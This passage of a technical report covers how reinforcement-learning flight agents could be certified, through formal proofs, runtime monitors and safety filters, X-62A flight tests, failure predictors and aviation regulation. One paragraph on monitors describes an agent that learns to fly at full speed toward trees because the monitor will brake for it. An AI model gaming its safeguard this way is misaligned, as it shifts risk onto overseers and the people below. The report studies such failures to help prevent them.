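The drone then starts on the safe side and can never leave it. Suppose it is flying straight at a tree at distance d and speed v, and can brake at 5 m/s². A candidate is B = 0.25 + v²/10 − d, where v²/10 is the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, the drone needs 0.4 m to stop, so B is positive when the drone is less than 0.65 m from the tree. To meet the third condition, the policy must brake fully by the time the drone has only its stopping distance left.

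The third condition concerns only one step, so a network verifier can check it by combining the policy, the equations of motion and B into one large network. The safety certificates in the 2026 competition work much like this. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates and finding counterexamples to the other six.

A related set of 80 problems in the same competition involved a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. The controller's certificate was a Lyapunov function, whose value keeps falling as the drone settles, so a drone that starts with a low value never reaches a high one. Two tools, given about half a minute per problem, solved all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. No other tool solved more than nine.

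These results are encouraging for small controllers, but the quadrotor's developers trained the controller and its certificate together. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent comes without one, so somebody has to find a certificate after training, and there may be none to find. For the delivery drone's first agent, which broke the 0.25 m limit even in still air, no certificate for that limit could cover those conditions. (Engineers can also use barrier functions during flight to correct unsafe actions, which doesn't require a proof about the policy.)

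### What a proof takes for granted

A closed-loop proof applies to the model f, which may differ from the real drone. In the quadrotor problem, the developers had replaced even the equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them. If such a model omits the extra lift near the ground, a proof about landing doesn't account for that lift. Van Wesel and Goodloe warn that a violated assumption can invalidate all the verification that depends on it.

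Sensors are harder to model than motion. Another competition problem involves an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Its developers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, but the results cover only images that the second network can generate, so they don't cover puddles if it never generates one. A proof about the delivery drone would need a model of what its rangefinder detects in every permitted forest. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists finding correct and useful simplifications of the environment as an open problem for reinforcement learning.

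The property can also be wrong, as the second ACAS Xu property was, or too narrow. For example, a drone that never takes off would satisfy the property that it never comes within 0.25 m of a tree.

The third assumption, made in many proofs, is that arithmetic is exact, but computers round numbers. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed reference program, but note that numerical details could still change the verdict on borderline cases. A developer can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter property. If rounding could shift a result by at most 1 mm, a proof of 0.26 m would leave enough margin.

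### What DO-333 would accept

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. The applicant must express each property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify every assumption, and use a sound method, which never reports a false property as proven. For a neural policy, the main objectives might fare as follows:

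| Objective | What a proof could contribute |
| --- | --- |
| The software meets its high-level requirements | A proof about the policy for limits on commands; a closed-loop proof for limits on the flight, such as 0.25 m |
| The requirements are precise and consistent | Some help, because writing them formally exposes vague wording and contradictions |
| Requirements trace to low-level requirements and code | Nothing, because the weights still have no readable design |
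| Tests cover the code's structure | A possible substitute, with further conditions |
| The software works on the aircraft's own computer | Little; the applicant still has to run tests on that computer |

A proof adds the most in the first row because it covers the inputs between the tested ones, although only for one property at a time.

The conditions on coverage are harder to meet. If proofs replace tests, the applicant must show under DO-333 that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the software has no unintended data flows or unexplained code. The drone's three limits do not specify most of its behaviour, so proving all three would not show that the set is complete.

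The applicant would also have to qualify the verifier as a tool, because an incorrect "proven" result could hide a dangerous fault. The competition's error counts suggest that this would be difficult for large, fast-changing research software. It may be better for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much smaller program can check it, since the applicant could then qualify only the checker. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

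## Runtime monitors that limit an unproven agent

A proof about a policy must account for thousands of weights that no reviewer can interpret. A developer can avoid most of this work by leaving the policy unproven and adding a runtime monitor, separate software that checks the agent's commands in flight and overrides unsafe ones. The monitor can be short, ordinary code, which engineers can certify under DO-178C.

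### Moving the burden of proof

On the delivery drone, the agent's commands would go to the monitor instead of straight to the motors. The monitor compares the drone's speed and distance from obstacles with a safety limit, and passes safe commands on. It either corrects an unsafe command or hands control to a backup controller, a simple program that might only brake and hover.

The developer then has to show that the monitor detects danger in time and that the backup can keep the drone safe whatever state the drone is in when the backup takes over, and neither claim depends on what is inside the neural network.

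Suppose the customer accepts one crash in a million deliveries. Showing that the agent meets this target on its own would take about 3 million deliveries without a crash. If the agent needs an override on at most one delivery in 100, the monitor and backup can fail once in 10,000 overrides and still meet the target. A test of 299 deliveries without an override would support the claim about the agent. For the monitor and backup, engineers could run about 30,000 simulated emergencies and also read the code. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the agent does. If both depend on a rangefinder that can't detect washing lines, both will fail when a washing line is in the way.

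The standards organisation ASTM International has written this design into F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers assurance at run time as an alternative to assurance at design time, including for functions whose developers can't produce the usual DO-178C evidence. It divides the protection into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which can be a human pilot. These parts must meet the assurance level required by a safety assessment of the aircraft. The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the unproven function after certification with few changes to the approval. One appendix covers a machine-learning autopilot.

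The 2021 edition of ASTM's standard replaced one from 2017 and was still listed as active in June 2026. ASTM anticipates that the standard will provide a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify, but complying with it is not the same as approval.

### How early the monitor must act

The monitor has to act while the drone can still stop. If the drone flies at speed v, brakes at a and responds after a delay t, it needs this distance from the obstacle:

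distance = v²/(2a) + v × t + 0.25 m

At 15 m/s, with an assumed deceleration of 10 m/s², braking takes 225/20 = 11.25 m. Adding the required separation of 0.25 m gives 11.5 m. A delay of 0.1 s adds another 1.5 m, so the monitor must act at 13 m. If a heavy package halved the deceleration, it would have to act at 24.25 m.

The monitor also can't react to an obstacle before the rangefinder detects it, so the detection range limits how fast the drone may fly. With the same deceleration and the 0.1 s delay, the limits are:

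| Obstacle detected at | Highest safe speed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 m | 5 m/s |
| 5 m | 8.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 13 m/s |
| 13 m | 15 m/s |

A rangefinder might detect a trunk at 13 m but a thin branch only at 2 m. The drone would have to slow to 5 m/s wherever there could be thin branches, even if the agent could fly the route safely at 15 m/s.

### Switching to a backup

Engineers call the switching design Simplex. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule as a formula:

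u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, otherwise u_b

Here u_des is the agent's command, u_b is the backup's, and u_act is the one that reaches the motors.

The difficult part is working out which states are safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an algorithm for one version of the monitor, which predicts where the agent's command would take the vehicle and then simulates the backup controller from there. The monitor passes the command only if the whole simulated path is safe and ends in a state that the backup can maintain, such as hovering.

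Suppose this monitor runs every 0.1 s, the brakes respond at once, and the drone is flying at 15 m/s towards a trunk 13.5 m away. If the agent commands the drone to hold that speed, it will be 12 m from the trunk at the next step. Braking from there would leave 0.75 m, so the monitor allows the command. One step later, the same command would take the drone to 10.5 m, which is too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the command and brakes, and the drone stops 0.75 m from the trunk.

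The design also needs a rule for returning control. If the agent regains control as soon as the drone is safe, it may accelerate towards the same trunk, and the drone will lurch back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

### Shields computed from a model

A shield blocks individual actions that a formal model shows to be unsafe. Engineers usually compute the permitted actions before the flight by working backwards from the accidents in that model.

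Take a simplified model that divides the path to a tree into cells of 1 m. At each step, the agent can raise the drone's speed by one cell per step, hold it or lower it by one, and the drone then moves at the new speed. The computation goes as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the drone has hit the tree.
2. Mark every state from which all the available actions lead to a marked state. A drone 1 m away at speed 2 is an example, because even slowing to speed 1 takes it into the tree.
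3. Repeat step 2 until no new states turn up. The next pass marks a drone 3 m away at speed 3, because slowing to speed 2 leaves it 1 m away at that speed.

In flight, the shield blocks any action that leads to a marked state. If the drone is 6 m away at speed 3, holding its speed would put it 3 m away at speed 3, so the shield permits only slowing down. The computation also rejects an action if any gust in the model could make it lead to a marked state.

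The guarantee is exact, but it applies only to the model, and the table grows quickly as variables are added. With 20 values for each of a drone's three position coordinates and three velocity components, the table has 64 million states. A second drone would raise that to about 4 × 10^15.

### Filters that correct the command

A safety filter tries to change the agent's command as little as possible. Engineers define a safety function h, which is positive when the drone has room to spare and zero at the limit. The filter then chooses the command closest to the agent's that satisfies:

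dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The drone can therefore use up a large margin quickly, but has to slow down as the margin shrinks. The safety function serves much the same purpose as a barrier certificate. However, the filter enforces the condition in flight, so nobody has to prove that the policy already meets it.

For the drone, h could be the distance left over after braking, d − 0.25 − v²/20. With α(h) = 2h and the drone still at 15 m/s, the filter would set these limits:

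| Distance to obstacle | h | What the filter permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 m | 7.5 | Holding speed, but no acceleration |
| 15.25 m | 3.75 | Braking at 5 m/s² or harder |
| 11.5 m | 0 | Only full braking at 10 m/s² |

At 15.25 m, the filter changes a command to hold speed into braking at 5 m/s², but passes a command to brake at 7 m/s² unchanged. The filter acts earlier and more gently than the switch. If α(h) were 5h, the filter would let the drone hold its speed until 14.5 m and then make it brake more sharply.

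*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists two weaknesses of such filters: chattering (rapid switching between commands) and the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. It favours Simplex when computing power and time are limited, although its own method is a form of Simplex. It also describes blending the two controllers' commands as hard to verify, because control passes between them continuously.

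Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, chose blending anyway and tested it on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also carried the AI agents. Their system simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin h along its path. It then mixes the commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

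If the constant β is 1, the backup's share is about 5% when h is 3, and 50% when h is 0.7. At the limit it is 100%.

Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 ft and inside its permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than they had modeled. The aircraft also bounced up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot tried to cross them.

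These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, even against hostile commands. But they did not test it with a learned agent, whose commands might be faster or stranger than a pilot's. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier-function filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

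### Learned agents aboard the X-62A

Learned agents have flown the real X-62A with an older, simpler monitor in place. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents for a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA (DARPA, 2023). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the AI learned dogfighting through "billions" of simulations. It flew 21 other missions from late 2022 before the programme began dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023.

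The monitor dates from the late 1990s, and the test school left it unchanged for the agents. The Air Current reports that it checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of a hypothetical formation flight, gives angle of attack, airspeed, g-force, roll rate and the movement of the control surfaces as examples of what such a monitor may check. In that plan, a separate monitor handles collisions and airspace boundaries and must act within the limits of the safety trips. The safety pilot backs up both monitors.

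Besides using the trips, the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules, according to a programme update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024).

Edwards Air Force Base says that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That statement doesn't cover automatic trips, and there seems to be no published count of them, so an outsider can't tell whether the agents flew safely or the monitor kept stopping them.

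The flights show how using a monitor shifted the burden of proof from the agent to the monitor. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says teams could update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Approval based on tests of one set of weights wouldn't have allowed this. But the X-62A's recovery function is a trained pilot in the cockpit, and a delivery drone has no pilot on board.

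The test school extended this work in April 2026 with two programmes, which Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In HAVE HEAT, agents used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. The 27 intercepts that Lockheed Martin announced in August probably come from this programme, since both accounts describe the same sensor pod. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but Kohler gives no results. The X-62's next upgrade will add a radar and more computing capacity. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* presents the aircraft as a complement to VENOM, the programme behind the agent-controlled F-16 flight of July 2026.

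### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor with fixed limits can miss danger in a situation that neither its designers nor the drone agent's training covered. Developers can add a detector that raises an alarm when an observation is too far from the training data, as one SAFE-RL reviewer proposed.

Checking each reading separately isn't enough. Suppose the agent usually flew fast in training only when trees were far away, so that speed and distance had a correlation of 0.9. A speed 1.5 standard deviations above average is ordinary, and so is a distance 1.5 standard deviations below average. Together they describe fast flight close to a tree, which almost never happened. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that takes correlation into account, is:

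D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is their correlation. For fast flight close to a tree, D is about 6.7. For equally fast flight at a distance 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is about 1.5. An alarm threshold of 4 would separate the two.

Familiarity doesn't reliably indicate whether an observation is safe, though. More training in wind, for example, would make wind familiar to the delivery drone's agent but wouldn't guarantee that the agent could cope with it. Even a low error rate can also produce frequent false alarms. A detector that checks ten observations a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks does so about every 17 minutes.

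### SMARLA's early warnings

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts failures directly, using the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward for each available action. Like STARLA, the same team's search method that recombines past episodes, SMARLA groups situations by these values. It then records which groups an episode has visited so far. From this record, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation.

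The forest learns from earlier test episodes of the same agent, labelled safe or unsafe. In operation, it updates its estimate at every time step, and the spread among its trees gives a confidence interval. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of that interval reaches 50%, which is cautious because the estimate itself can still be below 50%.

The researchers tried it on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and a highway simulation in which an agent drives among other cars. Each test had 1,000 episodes:

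| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning | Shortest warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps | 67 steps |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps | 1 step |

SMARLA's results on the two simple tasks are excellent. Highway driving is closer to flying through a forest, because the agent has to avoid obstacles that it can detect only within a certain range. On the highway task, SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions, and roughly half of its alarms were false. Its average warning of three steps may also be too short. If the drone's agent acted ten times a second, three steps would last 0.3 s. At 15 m/s, the drone would travel 4.5 m in that time, but it needs 11.25 m to brake.

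A stricter rule reduces false alarms but delays the warning. When Zolfagharian and colleagues waited for the lower end of the interval to reach 50%, the monitor raised no false alarms on Cart-Pole, but the average alarm came at step 57 instead of step 41.

SMARLA also has to handle groups of situations that never appeared in its training data. The researchers considered stopping the agent when it met one, but chose to ignore these groups because few appeared in their test episodes and SMARLA still made correct predictions. A drone at a new site could meet many more of them, which makes that choice harder to defend.

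SMARLA couldn't be used on the delivery drone without changes, because it needs Q-values for a fixed list of actions, which proximal policy optimisation doesn't produce. Like STARLA, it also needs examples of failure, which are scarce for a good agent. Since SMARLA is itself a learned model, it seems better suited to giving early warnings than to replacing a readable monitor with fixed limits.

### Objections to relying on a monitor

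The most serious objection is that a monitor prevents only the hazards that someone modelled. The XQ-58A's flight computer, for example, had no rule against unsafe combinations of commands. Supporters of monitors can reply that testing has the same weakness, and that a missing rule is easier to add to readable code than to a neural network. Giving the monitor its own sensor, so that it doesn't share all of the agent's blind spots, makes a missed hazard less likely, but the monitor's guarantee still covers only what its model includes.

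Some tasks also lack a safe backup. Hovering is usually safe for a drone, but not if its battery is nearly empty or another aircraft is heading straight for it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Singletary and colleagues used a turn as the backup. One solution is to keep the agent out of any state from which the backup wouldn't work, for example by sending the drone home while it still has enough charge. But that rule might entirely forbid a flight through a narrow gap between trees. ASTM doesn't claim that its architecture fits every use.

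A more ordinary problem is nuisance interventions, in which the monitor stops a drone that was in no danger. These happen often because the monitor has to be designed for weak brakes and slow sensors. Unnecessary braking can delay deliveries and create hazards, such as a collision with a drone following behind. The X-62A system also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and Singletary and colleagues suggest improving the backup manoeuvre or adjusting how the commands blend. Better measurements of the drone's braking and delays would also let engineers justify smaller margins.

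The monitor can also change what the agent learns. If the agent trains with the monitor switched on and loses no reward for being overridden, it may learn to fly at full speed towards trees, because the monitor brakes in time. Suppose the agent then needs ten overrides per delivery instead of one per 100 deliveries. A monitor that fails once in 10,000 overrides would allow about one crash per 1,000 deliveries, which is 1,000 times the customer's limit.

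Developers can discourage this by penalising every intervention or by ending the training episode when one occurs. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* suggests that safety trips can end training episodes, and describes planned flights to evaluate agents trained with and without a separate collision and airspace monitor. But an agent trained without a monitor may be overridden for the first time in service and regain control in a position it has never experienced. Developers could test for both problems by flying the agent in simulation with the monitor off and then on, and reporting the number of interventions as well as crashes.

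## What regulators ask for

A monitor, a proof or a test record helps a developer only if the authority will accept that kind of evidence. Most authorities haven't yet said what evidence they will accept for reinforcement-learning agents. Civil aviation authorities have published the most detailed plans, but EASA's only formal rule proposal so far leaves these agents out.

### EASA's first rule proposal

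In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications for AI in aviation. It responds to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The draft covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in data without labels. EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

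The draft also depends on how much a person still decides. EASA's levels, with invented examples from drone delivery, are:

| Level | Division of work | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | AI analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting old flight records |
| 1 | AI assists a person, who decides | Suggesting a route to a remote pilot |
| 2 | AI acts, and a person oversees it and can override it at any moment | Flying the route while a remote pilot watches |
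| 3A | AI has full authority, and a remote person can step in when alerted | One operator responding to alarms from 50 drones |
| 3B | AI has full authority, and nobody is involved | Flying the route with no operator |

The November 2025 draft covers only levels 1 and 2. It does not cover the delivery drone, both because of how the drone's agent learned and because nobody watches each flight. Assigning a remote pilot to every drone would solve only the second problem.

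For the systems it does cover, the draft requires a risk assessment before an organisation asks for authorisation. According to EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training, validation and test data represent those conditions. They would need independent data sets, measurable performance indicators and records that investigators can trace. EASA would limit how critical the first AI systems can be and would not allow them to learn in operation.

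The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, this would rule out any neural policy that controls an aircraft, however well it performed. A developer could reply that a monitor whose logic people can read can overrule an opaque policy, although only for the hazards the monitor covers.

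EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In a September summary for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) didn't list the proposal among its recent work. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), published that month, described the agency as still moving toward domain-specific requirements.

Approvals may come much later than the rules. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and level 3B approvals in 2050. If those dates hold, the first reinforcement-learning agents that EASA approves will probably advise people instead of flying aircraft by themselves.

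### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and level 3 systems. The agency still called it a proposed issue in September.

A concept paper can affect applicants well before the rules take effect, even though it isn't law. EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with features that existing rules don't cover. An applicant with a reinforcement-learning agent might have to meet objectives from Issue 03 in the same way.

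EASA's announcement doesn't set out the objectives for reinforcement learning. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the foreword and introduction, describes several general ideas that would matter for an agent. One is that an applicant who can't trace an action to a requirement can instead show that it happened within the declared operating conditions. This "proxy" is practical for a policy network because a reviewer can compare the wind and visibility on any flight with the approved limits. It is weaker than a trace, since a drone can hit a tree while within its declared conditions, so the applicant still needs evidence of how the policy behaves there.

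EASA also describes the left side of its W-shaped process as managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data, which suits an agent that generates its own data. A reviewer could ask why the drone's developer chose particular forests, how often each kind appeared in training and which ones the developer reserved for testing.

Another idea is to collect experience through "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real operations to gather data but usually controls nothing. For instance, if a conventional autopilot flew the delivery drone, the agent could receive the same sensor readings and record the commands it would have given.

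Shadow operations would show whether real observations resemble those in training, without risking a crash. They would show much less about how well the agent flies. If the agent always turns slightly too weakly, the log will contain many small disagreements with the autopilot, but the autopilot will keep the drone on course, so the agent will never reach the positions its own mistakes would lead to.

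Issue 03 would also let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system has a "net safety benefit", meaning it makes operations safer overall. The level could never be lowered for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. Under DO-178C, moving from level B to level C would remove seven objectives and most of the independent checking.

A good argument for this credit is that authorities who consider only what happens when a system fails may keep out a collision-avoidance agent that would prevent more deaths than it caused. But measuring the benefit before giving the credit is difficult.

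Suppose drones with a conventional autopilot crash once in 10,000 flights, and a new agent crashes half as often. One way to show with 95% confidence that the agent is better is to fly it 30,000 times without a crash, but it has only about a 22% chance of doing that, even though it is better. The credit would therefore be easiest to justify where accidents are frequent enough for their rate to be measured.

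For level 3, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. A runtime monitor might do part of this job, but one that checks only speed and distance won't detect children playing where the drone is about to land, though a person might. An applicant would have to list what a human overseer would have caught and show which of those the oversight system can detect.

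### Questions an applicant should expect

In its September paper, EASA suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants early on, including what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and who remains responsible when an advanced system acts. For the delivery drone, a good answer to the first question would name specific conditions, such as wind above 4.5 m/s or trees in clusters, and explain how the drone recognises them.

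One question is how the applicant selected and labelled its data sets. For an agent, a useful answer would instead cover the reward function and how the applicant chose the training episodes. An authority that used the question unchanged could miss a badly designed reward.

The paper also requires qualification for AI-based tools if approved organisations rely on their output in safety-related work without full, independent verification. Tools whose output is verified this way may not need qualification.

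How the rule applies to adaptive stress testing depends on what the developer claims. If the adversary finds a crash, testers can confirm it without trusting the adversary by replaying the gusts that caused it, but if it finds none, they have no output to check. A developer who only wants to find faults could probably use the adversary as it is. One who offers a search that found no crashes as evidence of safety would need to show that the search is good at finding them.

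### The FAA and ED-324/ARP6983

The FAA is at an earlier stage. Under its 2024 roadmap, a frozen policy would presumably count as learned AI regardless of how it was trained, but an applicant can't determine from that classification what evidence would be enough.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance that adapts existing standards to AI. Applicants have to establish a model's limits, identify where confidence in it falls, and show that those limits don't create an unacceptable risk. For now, a developer with a novel system would have to agree on its requirements with the FAA project by project.

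The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late as well. In slides from June, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed its planned publication date as the end of 2026. EUROCAE plans a report for 2027 on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, so the first edition probably won't settle how to approve an agent.

### The Delft proposal

Ribeiro and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, designed their 2024 proposal specifically for reinforcement learning in air transport. It has four levels, from A (the most demanding) to D. The level depends on how critical the application is and how much autonomy the agent has.

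Unlike DO-178C's levels, these levels take autonomy into account. This makes sense because a pilot can reject a bad suggestion before it takes effect, but may not have time to stop a bad command. Still, a person's presence shouldn't automatically lower the level. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. If a remote pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and respond, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 30 m in that time. A developer who wants a lower level because a pilot is watching should have to measure the pilot's response time.

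Ribeiro and colleagues ask for evidence on five subjects. For the delivery drone, it might include:

| Subject | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm | The network's structure, the training settings and the saved weights |
| Environment | Recorded gusts and delays, compared with the simulated ones |
| Controlled vehicle | Measured top speed, braking and response time |
| Actions | A check that every command stays within the permitted range |
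| Hazards | The ways in which the drone could cause harm, and what prevents each one |

The list is useful because it separates errors in the simulated surroundings from errors in the simulated vehicle, which need different measurements. An applicant can record gusts at the delivery site without flying the drone, but has to fly it to measure how it brakes with a heavy package.

### Whether anyone could meet level A

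At level A, Ribeiro and colleagues want tests to cover all ranges of uncertainty. If this means testing every possible value, it is impossible, because wind speed alone can take infinitely many values between 4 and 5 m/s.

In a more practical reading, the developer divides each uncertain quantity into ranges and tests every combination. Eight quantities with ten ranges each give 100 million combinations. A thousand computers, each simulating one flight per second, would simulate each combination once in about 28 hours.

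One flight per combination is little evidence of reliability, though. To show a success rate of at least 99% in each combination, the developer would need 299 flights per combination without a failure, which would take the same computers nearly a year to run. The agent would also need a true success rate well above 99% to get through them all. Adding a ninth quantity would multiply the time by ten.

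*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center trained small neural networks to imitate advice tables for simplified versions of ACAS X. They checked each network's answers against the table at every grid point and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller table.

The system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The networks got at least 97% of the entries right in the best designs, and the small tables corrected the rest, so the combined system gives the right answer at every point on the grid. For horizontal manoeuvres, it takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table.

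Three features of the problem made this possible, and the delivery drone has none of them:

- The problem was small. Both aircraft in the horizontal version flew at a constant 200 feet per second, and the state spaces of the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.
- The researchers had the right answer for every entry. The drone's developer has no table of correct commands to compare with the policy.
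- The system only had to match the table at the grid points. The check doesn't cover the situations between them.

Closed-loop proofs could cover whole ranges of values instead of single points, but so far they work mainly for small controllers and depend on a model of the surroundings. The developer of a forest drone could therefore meet level A only if its definition stated which quantities count, how finely to divide them and how many flights each combination needs. An authority that adopted the Delft levels would have to specify all three. Otherwise, one applicant might claim level A after 100 million flights and another after 30 billion.

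### Road vehicles, machinery, medicine and defence

Road-vehicle approval depends on where the manufacturer sells the vehicle. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no authority approves the driving software before sale. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated driving systems. An authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety, reviews its safety concept, and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the simulation is credible. This requirement is the closest to what approving an agent needs, but it covers the simulator used for testing, which may differ from the one used for training. Among industry standards, ELISA lists ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which covers safety and AI in road vehicles.

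For machinery, the rules depend mainly on whether the agent performs a safety function. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it's less clear how it applies to a frozen policy. A manufacturer can often avoid the problem by keeping the agent out of the safety function. If a learned policy moves a robot arm and a conventional light curtain stops the arm when someone reaches in, the light curtain is the safety component. The manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the whole machine, including the risk that the arm throws what it's holding. ELISA also lists a draft standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

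Medical regulators put more weight on evidence from patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices describe the model, its data, its risks, its validation and their plans for monitoring it. For a reinforcement-learning agent that sets insulin doses, the hardest part would be showing what happens when its doses differ from a doctor's, because old patient records contain only the results of doses that doctors chose. A developer can estimate the results of the agent's doses with a simulated patient or statistical methods, but a controlled trial would be much stronger evidence. Even a large trial can be too small to reveal a rare overdose, so dose limits would remain important.

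In US defence, the customer and the authority are often the same organisation. An autonomous weapon has to comply with Directive 3000.09 as well as materiel release and MIL-STD-882. As revised in 2023, the directive requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, and it requires realistic testing against adversaries that adapt. This testing requirement is tougher than anything in the civil rules, and a test with adversarial policies could provide some of the evidence. But the Pentagon can accept risks that a civil authority would refuse, because it can weigh them against the risk of sending soldiers without the system. Military approval is therefore weak evidence that a civil authority would approve the same agent.

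### The EU AI Act

The AI Act overlaps with several of these regimes. It classes some AI systems as high-risk and sets requirements for risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and the operation of critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws

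Aircraft makers will mostly meet the Act's high-risk requirements as part of aviation approval, rather than applying the Act directly. Article 108 requires the EU to take those requirements into account in its aviation rules, and EASA's November 2025 draft is intended to do this. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The Act as adopted in 2024 treated machinery differently. A learned safety component counted as high-risk if machinery law required an outside assessment of it, and its maker had to meet the Act's requirements directly. Negotiations over the 2026 amendment revisited this overlap between the two laws, so a robot maker should work from the amended text rather than guides to the 2024 version.

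The Act's requirements on collecting and labelling data fit an agent about as badly as EASA's do. Its accuracy and robustness requirements are easier to apply because they concern the finished system, and a provider could use perturbation tests as evidence.

### Language-model agents

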